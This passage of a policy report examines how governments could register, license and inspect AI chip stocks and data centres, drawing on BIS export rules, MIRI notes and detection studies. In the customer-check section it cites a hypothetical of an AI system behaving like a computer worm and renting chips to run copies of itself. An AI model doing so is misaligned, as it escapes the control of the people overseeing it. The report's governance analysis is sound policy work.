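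| Compensation or buy-back | Taxpayers | Owner gets a better price from a smuggler | Until the state collects the chips |
| Switching off or retrofitting | State or manufacturer | Owner restarts the chips or defeats the added hardware | One to three years for a retrofit |
| Exemption until retirement | Nobody directly | Same as registration, without inspections if the chips are also unregistered | As long as the chips work |

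Registering chips where they are is cheap but does not control what they compute. It suits owners whose stocks are only slightly above the holding limit, because each would need years to complete a dangerous training run alone. The main worry is that many such owners could pool their chips, as volunteers did to train Covenant-72B.

A university or hospital that moved its chips to a licensed site would have to use them remotely. The MIRI notes call this no great burden because cloud customers already work that way, which is reasonable for many users but less so for a hospital that keeps patients' scans on its own network. To ease the change, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that governments could offer tax incentives or help with infrastructure to small owners who put their chips in large data centres, and a public computing service cheap enough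 that universities would not need to own chips.

Buying the 400,000 chips in the example above would cost about $12.5 billion at 2025 prices. Older chips should cost less, but a new restriction on supply could push their price up. A generous offer also encourages people to buy chips to resell to the government. Limiting payments to chips that appear in sales records from before the announcement would largely prevent this and give owners a reason to help complete the records.

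Regulators cannot disable most existing chips remotely, because manufacturers did not build them to allow this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a retrofit that encloses a chip with a small security processor, so that tampering destroys the chip. The paper estimates that the retrofit would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. It could shorten an exemption, but governments would still need the census to know where the chips were.

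Exempting existing chips until they are retired is the easiest option to pass into law. If Anyone Builds It says that AI chips typically last only a few years, so the problem should shrink by itself. But that estimate comes from a market where owners can buy faster replacements. If licensing made new chips hard to get, owners would keep old ones running longer and could sell them for more. A sensible exemption would therefore require owners to register their chips, and would end when they sell the chips, move them or connect them to another site.

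The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an idea of how long such a transition can take. When it came into force in 1997, members had 30 days to declare their stocks and ten years to destroy them. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States, the last of them to finish, did so in July 2023, some 16 years after the original deadline. Moving servers is much easier than safely burning nerve agent, so bringing chips into licensed sites should not take decades. But the convention suggests that governments can declare their stocks quickly even when dealing with them is slow.

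Inspectors can verify what a country declares without establishing that the declaration is complete, as happened with Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, which other countries removed or destroyed. In 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Chip owners would have a stronger motive to hold something back, because a hidden chip can earn money every day.

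### Finding undeclared sites

Investigators can look for chips missing from the records or for buildings that might contain them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking the chips. More than 80% of the power data centres use goes to work other than AI, so a search for data centres would mostly find the wrong buildings, some of which house sensitive government networks. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips. According to the paper, searches for secret sites would probably help, but an agreement should not depend on them.

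*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) describes ten ways to detect violations and how a violator could evade each one. Customs data would show, for instance, a surge of chips into a region whose declared sites could not use them. Banks could flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspicious payments. Violators could evade these checks by making chips domestically, using older ones or buying through shell companies. Older chips are a particular problem for the transition because many changed hands before anyone was tracking them.

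Satellite images work well for finding large sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a building with 10,000 H100s covers only about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller ones, so towers beside a small building are unusual. One automated classifier correctly identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about infrared images, since heat is hard to hide, but they note that a violator could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water.

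Electricity records reveal sites that draw a steady load day and night. Wasil and colleagues suggest that investigators could convert a site's energy use into a rough figure for its computation. But many other businesses have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, as well as smelters, paper mills and large hospitals. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, the same as 5,500 American homes. A state could also generate the power itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more.

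Inspections give the most reliable evidence, but inspectors need to know where to go. For declared sites, Wasil and colleagues cite the New START treaty, which allowed 18 inspections a year to count American and Russian nuclear weapons. For undeclared sites, they cite challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which let a state that suspects a violation demand a visit at short notice. No state seems to have ever requested one, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. An AI agreement that relied on challenge inspections would need members willing to request them.

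Informants can reveal sites that look ordinary from outside. Wasil and colleagues use the US Securities and Exchange Commission as their model. It pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 the bank Merrill Lynch settled a case over misuse of customers' funds for $415 million, and three people who had reported the misuse later shared $83 million. This approach suits cases where a company hides chips from its own government. It would be weaker against a government that hides chips itself, because the state can watch its staff and stop them from contacting anyone. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews with employees as a partial remedy. Smaller sites also have fewer employees who could report them.

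The detection studies give fairly similar estimates of the smallest site that can be found. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was trying to hide them, though they warn that this figure rests on a single analysis of public data. They would not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 going undetected if the operators concealed them. The MIRI notes also give about 10,000 as the limit for intelligence services, with detection uncertain at 1,000 and probably quite difficult below 100. Intelligence agencies may do better than public research suggests, since they can combine satellite images with intercepted messages and spies.

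### What a hidden stock could train

Suppose that the world's stock were 10 million H100-equivalents and that owners failed to declare 1% of it. If someone assembled those 100,000 chips and ran them at 50% utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), they would perform:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is nearly four-fifths of the computation used for Grok 4 and about 390 times the MIRI cap, which the chips would reach in under six hours. The actual stock at the end of 2025 was about twice as large, so 1% of it could exceed Grok 4's total in the same 90 days.

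A single site with 100,000 H100s needs about 100 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal. The owner could instead split the chips into about eight sites of 12,500. Epoch AI estimates that training across eight sites takes 1.5 times as much computation as training at one, which would reduce the useful total to about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the same trend held for 1,000 sites with 100 chips each, training would take nearly four times as much computation, and the useful total would be about 10²⁶ FLOP. The owner would lose about three quarters of the computing power, but the sites would be almost invisible from outside. However, far more people would have to keep the project secret, and nobody has trained a large model across that many sites.

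Hidden chips also break, and their owner could not openly order spare parts. The table uses illustrative loss rates of 10% of the working chips each year for a careful owner and 25% for a careless one.

| Years in hiding | Chips left at 10% loss | 90-day run (FLOP) | Chips left at 25% loss | 90-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 90,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 75,000 | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
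| 3 | 73,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 42,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 | 59,000 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 24,000 | 9 × 10²⁵ |

Even the careless owner could still exceed the MIRI cap about 90 times over after five years. Better algorithms would also make the remaining chips more useful. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, the careless owner's 42,000 chips could achieve after three years what would take about 1.1 million chips with the original methods. The owner would have to lose two thirds of the chips every year to cancel out that progress. Waiting for hidden chips to wear out is therefore a poor strategy unless research also slows, which is one reason the MIRI draft restricts it.

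Aarne and Petrie are less worried about algorithmic progress, because the same advances also help developers with more computing power, who stay ahead and can use their better models for defence. That argument works if licensed runs can keep growing, but under a fixed cap they can't, and a hidden project could overtake the licensed developers.

Hidden chips become easier to find as they age, relative to newer ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that computation per watt improves about 1.6-fold each year, so after three years new chips could match the computing power of the hidden stock with about a quarter of the electricity. A cheat who could obtain new chips would have a much smaller site to conceal, so the census matters most if governments also track every new chip from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that investigators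 would then need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement starts, because nobody could add to it afterwards.

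## Licensing a facility and its operator

A facility licence would name the building, the chips allowed in it and the operator responsible for it. The closest precedent was the US "validated end user" scheme, which let approved data centres abroad receive advanced chips without a separate export licence for each shipment. BIS removed the scheme in November 2026, but its published conditions still show in detail what a facility licence could contain.

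### Applying for a licence

BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) notes that different companies may own a data centre's building, guard it, own the servers and control access to them. BIS asked the owner of the chips to apply and to name the other companies, which might then have to give written assurances. This arrangement suits export control, where a main worry is that the owner will resell the chips. A system that caps training runs should instead license the company that decides which jobs start, because the owner may be a leasing firm that never touches the machines. The owner could sign a separate undertaking not to move the chips without permission.

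BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists what applicants had to submit, including the address of every site, the applicant's ownership, the chips it wanted and why, its security arrangements, and how much computing power each use would need. Inspectors could compare the planned computing power for each use with later records. If an operator had planned to use most of its chips to run finished models but spent most of its chip-hours on training, inspectors could ask about that difference first.

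Applicants seeking approval for a single country also had to explain how they would verify that the chips had stayed there. BIS gave the example of timing messages between the chips and nearby secure servers. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres from the server. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away, but never closer. To fake a quick answer, a smuggler would need a second device near the server with a copy of the chip's cryptographic key.

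A licence under a run cap would also need a site plan showing the server rooms, the power supply and the outside network connections, which help the regulator decide whether to count the site together with others. Before the site opened, inspectors would compare the building with the plan, count the chips, set off an alarm and run a test job of known size. A job that occupies 1,000 chips for two hours should add 2,000 chip-hours to the meter.

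Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, a committee from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce had 30 days to decide on a complete application, not counting time spent waiting for further information. That may be long enough to read a security plan, but it leaves little time for an inspection. The regulator could review a new site's plan during construction, but existing sites are harder. Suppose governments had the MIRI draft's 120 days to license the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. A team of five that needed two weeks per site could visit eight, so the work would take between 210 and 830 inspectors. Governments would have to train them in advance, or issue provisional licences based on operators' declarations and inspect later.

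### What the licence would require

The table sets out the main conditions, what each one prevents, and how an inspector could tell that an operator had stopped meeting it.

| Condition | Failure it prevents | Signs of a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Site plan and chip inventory | Operator adds, removes or links chips without telling the regulator | Sampled serial numbers don't match the list; cables lead to places not on the plan |
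| Physical security | Thieves take chips or storage drives | Guards respond slowly to a test alarm; the entry log has gaps |
| Computer security | Intruders copy a model or start their own jobs | Outside audit is overdue; a former employee's account still works |
| Tamper-evident metering | Operator under-reports computation | Broken seals; missing log entries; totals that don't fit the electricity used |
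| Job records | Operator hides a run or splits it into smaller ones | Chip-hours with no job or customer attached |
| Inspectors' access | Operator removes evidence before a visit | Delays at the gate; locked rooms; missing records |
| Named responsible officers | Nobody on duty has the authority to stop a job | Post is vacant; the officer can't show how to halt a job |
| Financial standing | An operator short of money sells chips or cuts security | Late accounts; unpaid guards; new loans secured on the chips |

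Specific conditions are easier to inspect than general ones. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, which contained the conditions under the 2025 rule, banned windows in the core server areas. It also required either a roving guard patrol at all hours or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response time, which an inspector can measure. The supplement required "procedures" to prevent anyone seizing the chips, but an inspector can do little more than read those.

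Operators had to meet the computer security standard that the US government sets for cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Because an operator could fall below the standard between audits, BIS also required operators to report any failure themselves.

Stricter rules applied to the weights (parameters) of the most advanced models, because anyone who copies them has the model. Any connection that could leak all the weights within six months had to go through a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For a trillion-parameter model of 2,000 gigabytes, the threshold is roughly 130 kilobytes per second, far slower than a home internet connection, so the rule would cover almost every useful route to the weights.

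BIS's conditions were weakest on metering. Operators had to keep usage logs, and the original 2024 rule also required them to describe how they were using their computing power, but BIS didn't require a sealed meter that the operator couldn't alter. Enforcing a cap on training runs requires a measure that is independent of the operator's records, such as electricity use. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the job records account for 4 million, the chips should have been idle for the rest, and idle chips draw much less power. An electricity bill close to that of a fully loaded site would suggest that somebody had run unrecorded jobs.

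BIS required a signed promise of compliance from someone with authority to bind the company. A licence should also name an officer who can stop a job at any hour, and a deputy to cover absences. BIS also considered the applicant's finances, mainly as a sign of possible foreign influence. For a cap on training runs, insolvency is probably the bigger danger, because a lender that seized the chips would have no licence to hold them and a strong incentive to sell them.

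### Renewal, suspension and withdrawal

Operators replace chips every few years, so a licence that describes particular hardware soon goes out of date. A term of three to five years would be reasonable, with amendments for large deliveries in between. BIS treated an application as a continuing statement of fact and required operators to report any material change promptly (Federal Register, 2024). An applicant therefore couldn't promise strong security to win approval and quietly reduce it later. Under the 2025 conditions, operators also had to account for their chips every six months, including any lost, broken, moved or sold.

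The committee needed a unanimous vote to approve a data centre but only a majority to remove one. A facility licence could sensibly use the same rules, because one agency with serious doubts could block an approval, but one friendly agency couldn't stop the others from removing an operator.

Removal under the US scheme had limited effect, however, because it mainly stopped future deliveries and would have left the operator with the chips it had already received. A regulator enforcing a cap on training runs needs power over the chips on site. It could first forbid new large training runs, then stop deliveries, and shut the whole site only if those steps failed. Acting in stages makes the threat of enforcement more credible, since a cloud site may serve hospitals and banks, and a regulator whose only option was a full shutdown would hesitate to use it.

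If the regulator withdrew a licence permanently, the operator would have to send its chips to other licensed sites or have them destroyed. Inspectors would check each chip that left against the inventory, and the operator's duties would continue until the inspectors had accounted for every chip. Otherwise the months after a withdrawal would be the easiest time to sell chips illegally.

### The validated end user scheme

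BIS created the general validated end user programme in 2007, and it later covered approved companies in China and India. In October 2024 BIS extended it to foreign data centres, except those in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. An applicant's government had to give assurances about safe and secure use of the technology. BIS expected only about ten applications. It estimated that submitting one would take an average of 29.4 minutes, a standard figure for its licensing forms that does not measure the cost of preparing a security plan. Nixon Peabody (2024), a law firm, noted that BIS had not yet listed any approved data centres.

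The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split the data-centre status in two. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could apply for universal status, a single approval to build data centres in most of the world. Other companies could apply for national status, which covered one country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) gives the limit for national status as about 320,000 advanced chips through 2027.

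Companies with universal status could also place at most 25% of their AI computing power outside the allied countries, and at most 7% in any one non-allied country. US companies had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million H100-equivalents could therefore place 250,000 outside the allied countries but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would need sites in at least four to use its full allowance. These limits kept most computing power within reach of US or allied law, whatever happened at a particular site. But a company could place more chips abroad as its total stock grew, so the largest companies had the most room to expand.

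Most of the new requirements in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) were due to apply from 15 May 2025, and the main security conditions from January 2026. BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and US allies.

The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Companies had to judge for themselves how much of it to follow, as the law firm Pillsbury described. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether the announcement itself counted as a rule.

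The formal rescission took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the government never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the data-centre scheme among the provisions that BIS removed, which ended the requirement that approved operators ask permission for the largest training runs. The scheme's conditions are therefore useful as a drafting model, but not as evidence that operators would have complied or that inspectors would have noticed violations.

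Under the new rule, whether a licence is needed depends largely on where the chips are going and who uses the data centre. A site that already supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, but the rule sets no comparable security conditions for data centres in general.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of its remote access restrictions, since the agency had supported a bill to grant it that power, which Congress has not passed. Licensing data centres inside the United States would be even further from export control and would almost certainly need a new law.

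### The tiered plan of March 2026

Between the announcement and the formal rescission, US officials drafted a different system. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*, citing Bloomberg, described worldwide licensing in three tiers. Shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get a simplified review. Buyers of larger quantities would need clearance before applying for an export licence, and might have to disclose their business activities and accept inspections. If one company had 200,000 of the chips in a single country, that country's government would have to negotiate with Washington and promise to invest in American AI infrastructure.

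The tiers did not become law. The November rule replaced worldwide licensing with narrower controls, and Holland & Knight's summary of its main changes includes no such thresholds.

Reviewing larger sites more closely is still a good idea for a facility licence, but the thresholds were high. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so the lightest tier would have reached over 2,000 H100-equivalents, more than 100 times the MIRI limit. A buyer could also have split a large order into batches of 1,000 unless officials counted all the chips it owned. The investment condition would have weakened the scheme as a safety measure, because a government that wants an operator's money has a reason to overlook its failings.

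### Few large sites or many small ones

Nuclear power gives an idea of what close supervision requires. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long based at least two full-time inspectors at each plant, and it charges roughly $5 million a year per reactor. Licensing two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took nearly four years, from 2008 to 2012. Data centres should need less supervision, because a fault in one doesn't release radiation. But more of the work would come after opening, because a data centre changes its equipment every few years and its computing jobs every day, while a reactor keeps the same basic design for decades.

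The table applies the nuclear figures to the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, assuming every site is the same size. The last column compares a $5 million annual fee with the price of the chips spread over five years.

| Chips per site | Number of sites | Inspectors, at two per site | Fee as a share of yearly chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8% |
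| 100,000 | 200 | 400 | 0.8% |

Supervision on the nuclear model is affordable only for large sites. Small sites would have to rely on occasional visits and remote monitoring, which is one reason the MIRI draft would move small stocks of chips into larger facilities.

Large sites are also bigger targets. An attack on a site with 100,000 chips would remove only about 0.5% of the world's computing power, but it could stop a developer's main training run. Theft of model weights is a worse problem, because one break-in is enough and the owner can't make the weights secret again. Fewer sites mean fewer places to defend, but each may store the weights of several developers. On balance, concentration probably improves security if operators spend part of their savings on it. A very large site could justify a specialist security team that each of 100 small sites could not.

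The main economic objection is that licensing would entrench the largest cloud firms. A fixed fee that is negligible for a site with 100,000 chips could close a site with 1,000. The largest firms also have lawyers and security staff who already deal with government standards. Some rules favour incumbents directly. The November 2026 rule, for example, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. US-based recipients are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports, but local cloud firms are not.

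Supporters of licensing can reply that regulators control how the costs are divided among operators. An annual fee of $50 per H100-equivalent would raise about $1 billion from the world's stock and cost the owner of 1,000 chips only $50,000. Much of the remaining expense, such as guards and alarms, is for the building, so several small operators could share one licensed site and each hold a simpler licence for its own chips. They can also point out that the five largest owners' share of the world's AI computing power is growing even without licensing.

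The reply deals fairly well with costs but less well with dependence. If the owner of a shared site is a large cloud firm, its tenants are also its competitors, so the licence would have to require equal terms for all of them. A regulator may also come to depend on the companies it supervises. No government would lightly suspend all of Google's data centres, for example. Licensing each facility separately would help, because the regulator could close one Google site without threatening the rest.

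## Checking who the customer is

A secure and honestly run licensed facility can still train a model for someone who should not have one. Its operator would therefore have to check each customer before giving them access to chips, much as a bank checks who is opening an account. US officials have tried twice to require such checks by law. The first attempt stalled at the proposal stage. The second, an export rule for data centres abroad, has been in force since 19 November 2026.

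### The steps of a check

If a company from Singapore asks an operator in Norway for 2,000 H100s for two months, the operator first confirms that the company exists and that the person placing the order may act for it. It compares the company's documents with the public register and calls the company on a phone number that did not come from the order. When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, US cloud firms had no duty to make these checks before renting out advanced chips. Egan and Heim also give a reason for the checks that doesn't apply to banks, which is that an AI system behaving like a computer worm might try to rent chips to run copies of itself. Requiring a real legal entity would make that harder.

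The next check is on the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) describes the fixed test that US banks have applied since 2018. A bank must identify everyone who directly or indirectly holds 25% or more of a corporate customer, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. An investor with 60% of a holding company that owns half of the Singapore firm has an indirect stake of 30%, so the bank would identify that investor. Five investors with 20% each would all fall below the threshold, although together they own the whole company. The trained model's weights may also go to someone who holds no shares, so an operator should ask who will receive the model and who is paying for the run.

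The Singapore company may be a reseller that rents chips in bulk and rents them out to others. If so, the operator needs to find out who those others are, either by checking them itself or by requiring the reseller to run the same check and hand over the results. A customer that isn't a reseller can still act for somebody else, for example by training a model under contract.

The operator then asks what the chips are for. At this stage it can only record the answer and judge whether it is plausible. For example, it should expect a good explanation from a logistics company with twelve employees that wants 2,000 H100s. The answer becomes more useful later, when the operator can compare it with the job the customer runs.

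Once the operator has the names, it screens the company, its owners and its customers against official lists. One of these is the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. Screening catches little beyond listed names, and a new subsidiary will not appear on the list until officials add it, so the operator must first identify the company's owners correctly.

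Records should be complete enough for an inspector to repeat the check. If the operator can't establish who the customer is, it refuses the order and tells the regulator. Otherwise the customer could take the order to another operator that doesn't know about the failed check.

Under an order from February 2026, banks no longer have to verify the owners of an existing corporate customer whenever it opens another account. The Treasury proposed in November to make this change permanent and to let banks get ownership details from third parties if the customer certifies them. That may be sensible for current accounts, but computing operators have less reason to economise on checks. The 2,000 H100s in the example would cost about $62 million to buy at 2025 prices, so a fresh check before each large job would add almost nothing to the bill.

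### Egan and Heim's scheme

Checking every customer this thoroughly would be wasteful, since most cloud customers never use AI chips. Egan and Heim propose checking only customers whose total operations pass a threshold. The government would revise the threshold periodically, in consultation with industry, as training became more efficient.

Above the threshold, operators would verify identities, look for signs of fraud, keep records, and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile written by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order operators to refuse particular customers. Egan and Heim focus mainly on cloud firms, but they suggest that large technology companies might also keep records of their internal use.

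They opposed a blanket ban on renting chips to Chinese companies, which a bill in the US House had proposed in July 2023. They argued that a ban would cost American firms business and push Chinese developers towards Chinese chips or non-American cloud firms. They also argued that the government could watch first and restrict later, because a cloud firm can cut off a customer at any time. That argument is fairly strong for a customer that needs months of training, because a cut-off in the second month stops the run. It is weaker once the customer has finished training and downloaded the weights.

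A reporting threshold gives customers a reason to stay just below it. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could place 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with each of five operators, and none would see anything reportable. Bankers call this "structuring" when depositors split cash into sums too small to report. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) propose two remedies. Operators would report every six months how much computing power they rent to each region, so that officials could spot a surge of small jobs. They would also share information about customers approaching the threshold, using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two firms find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest.

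The second remedy would miss a customer who used five shell companies if operators compared only account names, so they would have to compare verified owners instead. Competitors that exchange customer data also risk breaking antitrust law, so Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance on what operators may share.

### Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 adopted part of this idea. As Heim and Egan summarise it, the Commerce Department had until 28 January 2024 to propose rules requiring US cloud firms to identify and report foreign customers training large models that could help with cyber attacks. The initial definition covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have to identify their customers too.

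Heim and Egan supported the 10²⁶ threshold because it left out existing models but would capture the next generation. Their main criticism was that the link to cyber attacks might lead a later definition to drop models that were dangerous in other ways, so they wanted the department to include those models explicitly.

Commerce published its proposal on 29 January 2024. It would have required cloud firms to have a written programme for identifying foreign customers, covering details such as name, address, payment source and internet address. Firms would also have had to ensure that their foreign resellers ran similar programmes, and to certify compliance to the department every year. They would have had to identify customers whatever the size of the account, and separately to report large AI training runs.

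The proposal never took effect. Commerce had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and none seems to have followed. The revocation did not by itself end the proposal, because the identification duties also rested on an earlier order on cyber attacks, from January 2021. The rule would have covered only foreign customers, so cloud firms would not have had to report training runs by domestic developers. A foreign developer could have tried to pass as domestic by setting up an American company.

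### The November 2026 rule

Export controls are another route to the same goal, but at first they did not cover renting out computing power. BIS had said so in 2009 and again in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). From October 2023 BIS required a licence to ship advanced chips to any country "for an entity" based in China, but Chinese companies still seemed free to rent the same chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the leading importers of advanced AI chips.

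The new rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer covered chips and servers when the supplier has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of access to or for certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include Russia, Iran and China, which is by far the most important. Morrison Foerster notes that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. BIS decides applications case by case, and no general licence exceptions apply.

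The rule covers data centres anywhere outside the United States, including those run by American cloud firms. National Law Review points out that renting chips in an American facility to a Chinese company falls outside the rule's text, because those chips have not left the country.

#### Counting the 12 million

Five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, with 72 chips each, exceed the threshold of about 760 H100s. Because access at linked data centres counts together, Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping the computing power for restricted customers separate from the rest.

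It is less clear whether an operator must add up access by unrelated customers. If two Chinese companies each rented 500 H100s, each would use 7.9 million TPP, below the threshold, but together they would use 15.8 million, above it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds no clear answer in the rule. A cautious operator would add them together, since access "to or for" such companies can be read as covering the group.

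BIS now says the 2023 rule always covered some rentals. According to Holland & Knight, BIS considers chips to be "for" a Chinese company if that company buys them, even indirectly, or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A Chinese customer using 600 of the 1,000 H100s at a small site would be over the old threshold but under the new one. At a site with 10,000, a customer using 1,000 would be over only the new threshold. BIS encourages companies that read the 2023 rule more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's account of the earlier law contestable.

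#### Knowledge and records

"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't avoid liability by not asking. Under a note to the rule, a supplier that wants to show it lacked knowledge must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks and be able to produce it for BIS. Those checks must cover whether persons in the listed countries own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre refuses to answer or can't, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

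This makes missing information count against the people who want to trade, which is a clear improvement on a rule that applies penalties only when someone's knowledge can be proved. It also makes the chip seller a check on the operator, because an operator with poor records will struggle to buy more chips even if no inspector ever visits.

A licence may be necessary even if the customer is based in an unrestricted country, when that customer trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one. The last case is very broad. A European developer that sells access to its model in many countries may have a few Chinese clients, and the operator hosting it would have to find out whether it does. Operators will probably have to rewrite contracts to get that information, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns.

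Law firms disagree about the ownership test. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) treats companies that Chinese persons own or control as restricted customers. Most other summaries apply the licence requirement only on the basis of a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, and mention ownership and control only as something the checks must reveal. On this narrower reading, a French company with a 30% Chinese shareholder would raise questions but not necessarily need a licence. According to National Law Review, BIS says in the rule's preamble that it wanted to prevent companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs, which explains why it asks for more than the parent's name.

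Katten suggests that operators screen customers and their owners, obtain written statements about use, including model training, and sign contracts that prohibit resale to restricted companies and allow the operator to audit and cut off the customer. It also suggests tracking the computing power each customer group holds across linked sites. These are most of the steps of a full customer check, but the rule does not set them out as a procedure that every operator must follow.

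#### Changes of use and the deadline

Export rules normally apply when goods move. This rule also covers chips already abroad, because it treats a change to a restricted use as a transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack under the same operator. Whoever has the hardware must comply, including a company that had no part in importing it. For example, a data centre in Finland that serves only European customers can buy its chips without this licence, but it needs one before it rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company two years later. Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this requirement in writing.

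Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that filing an application in time is not enough, so whether an operator meets the deadline depends partly on how quickly BIS works. Operators that continue without a licence face future export restrictions. The provision applies to "significant" computing power but does not define the term. WilmerHale think BIS probably means the 12 million threshold.

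#### The exclusion for recommender systems

Recommender systems need many AI chips, but BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. The rule therefore excludes computing power that a customer uses only for a commercial recommender system, defined as a tool "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. A tool that generates new text, images, software or other content does not meet this definition.

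The supplier must file a report naming the customer, the computing power and the checks it performed. Katten points to a conflict in the text. Under the preamble, operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, but the rule itself exempts them.

The exclusion is also the only part of the rule that depends on what the chips are doing. The same H100s can rank videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon, and no information about the customer will reveal the change. An operator relying on the exclusion would need a way to check the job itself.

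### Who the customer is and how large the run is

Apart from that exclusion, the rule depends on who the customer is, not on the size of the training run. The threshold limits computing speed but not how long a run can last. At 50% utilisation, 750 H100s perform 750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 3.75 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. They reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI cap, in about 31 days and 10²⁵ in about ten months. A run the size of GPT-4's would take around 20 months.

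The table applies the rule to four rentals outside the United States.

| Customer | H100s and time | FLOP at 50% utilisation | Licence under the 12 million threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company | 1,000 for one day | 4 × 10²² | Yes |
| Chinese company | 750 for ten months | 10²⁵ | No |
| Chinese company, through ten separate operators | 7,500 for ten months | 10²⁶, less any loss from splitting the run | Unclear; depends on whether the sites count as linked |
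| French company with no restricted owners or clients | 100,000 for 90 days | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | No |

The first customer needs a licence for a job less than 1/200 the size of the second's. This is reasonable for an export rule, since BIS wants to keep large amounts of computing power away from particular states, and a company with 1,000 chips today may keep them for years. A run cap would need the opposite test. The fourth customer's run is far above the MIRI cap, but nobody has a reason under the rule to ask about it.

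The third customer shows the structuring problem again. Each of the ten operators sees 11.9 million TPP and may honestly conclude that it is below the threshold. If the customer connects the sites for one training run, they may become "linked" without any operator knowing. BIS could find out only by comparing records from all ten, and the rule requires operators to keep such records available to suppliers, not to send them to a central register.

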